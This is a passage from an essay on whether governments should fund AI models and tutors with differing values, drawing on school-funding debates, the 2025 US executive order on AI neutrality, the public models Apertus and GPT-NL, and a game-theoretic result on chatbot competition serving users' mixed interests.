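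A parent whose child must use a state-chosen AI tutor has a good claim to an exemption, which is easy for the school to grant if a teacher or an ordinary textbook can do the same job. Her claim to an alternative tutor is stronger than her claim to an alternative school would be. The 20 Muslim and 10 Mennonite children who were too few to have their own schools could sit in the same classroom and use different tutors for homework. Since this would cost little, officials would have few good reasons to refuse under Galston's principle. Macedo could still object that children who never discuss the same answers lose part of what a common school is for, so the case for different tutors is stronger for homework than for class discussion.

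The case for funding models with different values is weaker in other public services. A benefits office's chatbot mainly has to state the rules correctly. Someone who distrusts it should be able to speak to a clerk, but she doesn't need a chatbot designed around her religion.

### What may a government demand of the models it buys?

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking," covers accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

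The White House budget office instructed agencies that December to write the principles into their contracts, collect documents from vendors about how their models work and what uses they allow, and give users a way to report answers that break the rules. A vendor that violates the terms and fails to fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

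The federal government has bought AI models from a fairly diverse set of companies. Fortune (2025) reported that agencies could get models from OpenAI and Anthropic for $1, Google's for 47 cents and Grok for 42 cents, while Meta offered its models free. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, kept the deals short so that no single model would dominate.

The neutrality principle has the problem that Ebels-Duggan found in neutral schools. The order's leading example of a dogma is "diversity, equity and inclusion," under which it lists ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. It names no dogma from the political right. Many Americans think systemic racism is a fact and many others think it is an ideology, but the order treats it as an ideology while requiring neutrality. The exception for judgments users request is more promising, because it lets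 a steerable model give a progressive or a Catholic answer to someone who wants one.

Still, a rule for the government's own tools is much easier to justify than a rule for everyone's. A department that wants software to draft letters has to specify how they should sound, just as it would instruct a clerk. Its choice doesn't stop companies from selling different models to other customers or citizens from using them. The order also draws this distinction, stating that the government should be hesitant to regulate private models. China's rule on "core socialist values" covers services offered to the whole public, so people there can't avoid it by switching to another lawful provider.

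The distinction weakens in two situations. First, a company that trains one main model for all its customers may change it for everyone to keep a government contract. The almost token prices these companies charge the government suggest that they value federal business for more than the immediate revenue. Second, a model treated as the government's own tool may talk to people who did not choose it. Officials may reasonably decide how a model that sorts their email should behave, but they need a better reason to decide what a tutor tells a nine-year-old about marriage. The argument for funding diverse schools therefore applies to the tutor but hardly at all to the email model.

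### Is a public model a common school?

Governments also pay to build models. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a language model trained on text in more than a thousand languages. They also published the training methods and a record of the data, and anyone may download, change and run the model. The developers wrote a charter for contested questions, based on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus, and trained the model to follow it.

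Apertus resembles a common school in that public institutions run it, taxpayers support it, and one set of values shapes its answers. But nobody has to use it, and a parish that dislikes its charter can train a copy on the catechism instead, so the public funding helps even groups that reject those values. Kuyper's complaint about the crutches also has little force here, because a free public model can't do much harm to religious competitors that already face free commercial chatbots.

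Unlike educational pluralism, Apertus doesn't provide money for the rewriting. A large church can hire engineers and rent computers, but a small congregation probably can't. Both would also start with a model weaker than the leading commercial ones.

The Netherlands pays for many kinds of school, but when its government decided in 2023 to fund a Dutch language model, it gave €13.5 million to a single project, GPT-NL. It wanted independence from foreign companies and respect for data and copyright rules. Estonia's ministry wanted a European supplier and an app that worked well in Estonian. These governments are treating language models more like roads or power lines than like schools. This is sensible for a model that summarizes documents, but it is a mistake if the same model will advise teenagers.

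### When does competition serve everyone?

Public money might be unnecessary if competition produced models that suited everyone. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* that competition can do this even when no company shares its users' goals.

In their model, companies first commit to how their chatbots will converse. Each user then picks the chatbot that helps her most, talks to it and acts on what she learns. Companies care about what users do, for instance whether they buy a product or vote for a candidate. In the *personalized* version, a company can treat each user differently, as it could with a chatbot that has memory. In the *anonymous* version, it must offer everyone the same chatbot.

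The main condition, called Weak Market Alignment, has two parts. Each company's satisfaction must be a sum of separate amounts for separate users, and each user's own interests must be a positive mixture of what different companies want from her. Apart from constants, this means

$$u^P_j \approx \sum_i \lambda_{j,i}\,F_{j,i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad u^U_i \approx \sum_j w_{j,i}\,F_{j,i}$$

$F_{j,i}$ measures how much company $j$ likes what user $i$ does, $\lambda_{j,i}$ is how much that user matters to the company, and $w_{j,i}$ is how much the company's wishes count in the user's interests. No weight may be negative.

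Suppose a young woman choosing a career cares about both her income and her religious observance. She can get advice from two chatbots, one run by a company that profits when users earn more and the other by a religious foundation that wants users to be observant. Neither provider shares her goals, but her goals are a mixture of theirs. If she is getting poor advice, a perfectly loyal chatbot would increase her income, her observance, or both. A provider that wants that increase would gain by offering her the loyal chatbot and winning her over. So when neither provider can gain by changing its chatbot, she must already be getting advice about as good as a loyal chatbot's.

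The proof gives a limit on how far she can fall short. If $B_i$ is what user $i$ would get from a perfectly loyal adviser who knew only what all the relevant companies know, then in any equilibrium she gets at least

$$B_i - 2\varepsilon_U - 2\varepsilon_P\,\mu_i, \qquad \mu_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{j,i}}{\lambda_{j,i}}$$

where $\varepsilon_U$ and $\varepsilon_P$ are the errors in the two approximations. If $\varepsilon_U$ is 0.02, $\varepsilon_P$ is 0.01 and $\mu_i$ is 2, she loses at most 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss grows when the companies her interests depend on care little about her, because $\lambda_{j,i}$ is then small.

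Competition can fail completely in the anonymous version. Collina and colleagues describe two companies and two users with identical needs. Each company would slightly like one user to be well informed, but would much rather the other did nothing. Neither company can inform one user without informing both, so neither tells them anything useful. Under stricter conditions, every user again does nearly as well as with a loyal adviser. Each company's goals must be a positive mixture of the users' own interests, every user must matter to at least one company, and companies must be able to reveal everything they know.

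Open models like Apertus fall under the anonymous version when people use them unchanged. A public developer that gave weight to every citizen's interests would meet the stricter condition, but one hostile to some group might not.

The researchers tested their conditions on American survey data, treating demographic groups as users and existing language models as companies. Mixtures of several models matched the groups' opinions much better than the best single model, and adding models improved the match. Some groups were consistently harder to match than others. The error for the stricter condition was roughly 30 to 40 percent larger. These results are encouraging for large groups, but the models in the data were not competing for users. The groups were also broad, sorted by traits such as party, income and religion, so we can't learn much from the survey about small communities such as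 the Mennonites.

The result weakens the case for a general subsidy but leaves room for a narrower one. If no company wants anything that matters to a small religious community, the first condition fails for its members. In the personalized version, a newcomer with unusual preferences does not harm existing users, but she gets no guarantee herself. The state could address this by funding a provider that cares about her community, because the theorem needs only some of the companies to meet the condition. But if no other provider cares about her community, the guarantee covers only what that provider knows. A weak model run by people who share her faith may still give her bad medical advice, so funding should help communities adapt strong models instead of building weak ones from scratch.

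The theorem also assumes that users can tell which chatbot serves them best, which a recent convert or a ten-year-old often can't. It leaves out prices, so it doesn't show that people who can't afford the good models will be well served. Its greatest limitation for schools is that it relies on choice, and pupils can't switch to a better tutor if the state puts the same one in every classroom.

### A pluralist scheme, and three tests

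A scheme modeled on educational pluralism might look like this:

1. An independent body tests every funded model for safety and factual accuracy, whatever its outlook.
2. Communities can get grants to adapt an approved model to their own outlook, as long as they tell users what it is.
3. Public schools that use AI tutors offer several approved ones, and let families decline them all.

This follows Berner's bargain, in which schools differ in ethos but prepare pupils for the same exams. A Calvinist tutor could teach that God made the world for a purpose, but would also have to explain evolution correctly.

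#### Cost

Adapting models should cost far less than building schools. Freedman proposes a system that uses a few shared scoring functions to capture most of the variation in people's preferences, and represents each person by a handful of weights on those functions. She cites research in which ten comparisons between answers were enough to estimate someone's weights. If 300 communities each got $50,000 (an invented figure), the total would be $15 million. South Korea's AI textbook program cost $850 million, and the government downgraded the textbooks to supplementary material after four months. Esade (2026) attributes the failure to the lack of a phased pilot.

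Some problems would remain. Freedman tested her system on simulated people. It also chooses among answers that the underlying model has written, so it can't pick a good Mennonite answer if the model never writes one. The independent body would have to retest every adaptation whenever the underlying model changed, which could cost more than the grants.

Low cost also weakens the case for public funding. A congregation that can raise $50,000 for a new roof can raise it for a chatbot, and then it isn't clear why atheists should contribute through their taxes. As with tuition, the argument is much stronger for helping poorer communities than for helping everyone.

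#### Who qualifies

A school needs pupils, teachers and a building, which discourages frivolous applications for funding, whereas a few people with a website could apply for a grant to adapt a chatbot. The Dutch ask founders of new schools to show that enough parents are interested, but a similar threshold for chatbots would exclude the tiny groups that the market is least likely to serve. If funding depended on usage instead, the count could be inflated, because one person can use five chatbots a day and software can imitate thousands of users.

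Officials would also have to decide whether to fund models from hateful groups. *Norwood* suggests that a state may refuse to fund models that favor one race while still permitting them. In the United States, religious groups would have a strong argument under *Carson* that a grant open to secular communities must be open to them too. Officials would then face a version of Colorado's dispute, such as whether a funded Catholic AI tutor may tell a pupil that her two mothers are not really married.

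#### Favoritism

Officials who write the tests can favor some outlooks without admitting it. Testing whether a model knows the boiling point of water is uncontroversial, but testing whether it is "accurate" about gender or the causes of poverty would enforce the government's opinion as if it were fact. The American order shows how easily this happens, since it combines a demand for truth with a list of disfavored ideas. Officials have just as much influence when they choose who judges the answers, as Freedman's juries showed.

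Suppliers create a similar risk. OpenAI is helping the University of Tartu and Stanford run the trial that will measure whether Estonia's app improves learning. The researchers need OpenAI's access and expertise, but a body deciding which models get public money shouldn't depend on the companies it judges.

Several safeguards would help. The body could publish its tests in advance, limit them to specific injuries and to facts that pupils' exams cover, and let rejected applicants appeal to a court. The state could copy the American government's short contracts with competing suppliers, so that no company became too hard to replace. Letting families choose among approved tutors would also reduce officials' power. But somebody would still have to decide which tutors to approve, and a community whose tutor was rejected could fairly ask why the state had to fund any tutors when its members could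 use a chatbot of their own at home.
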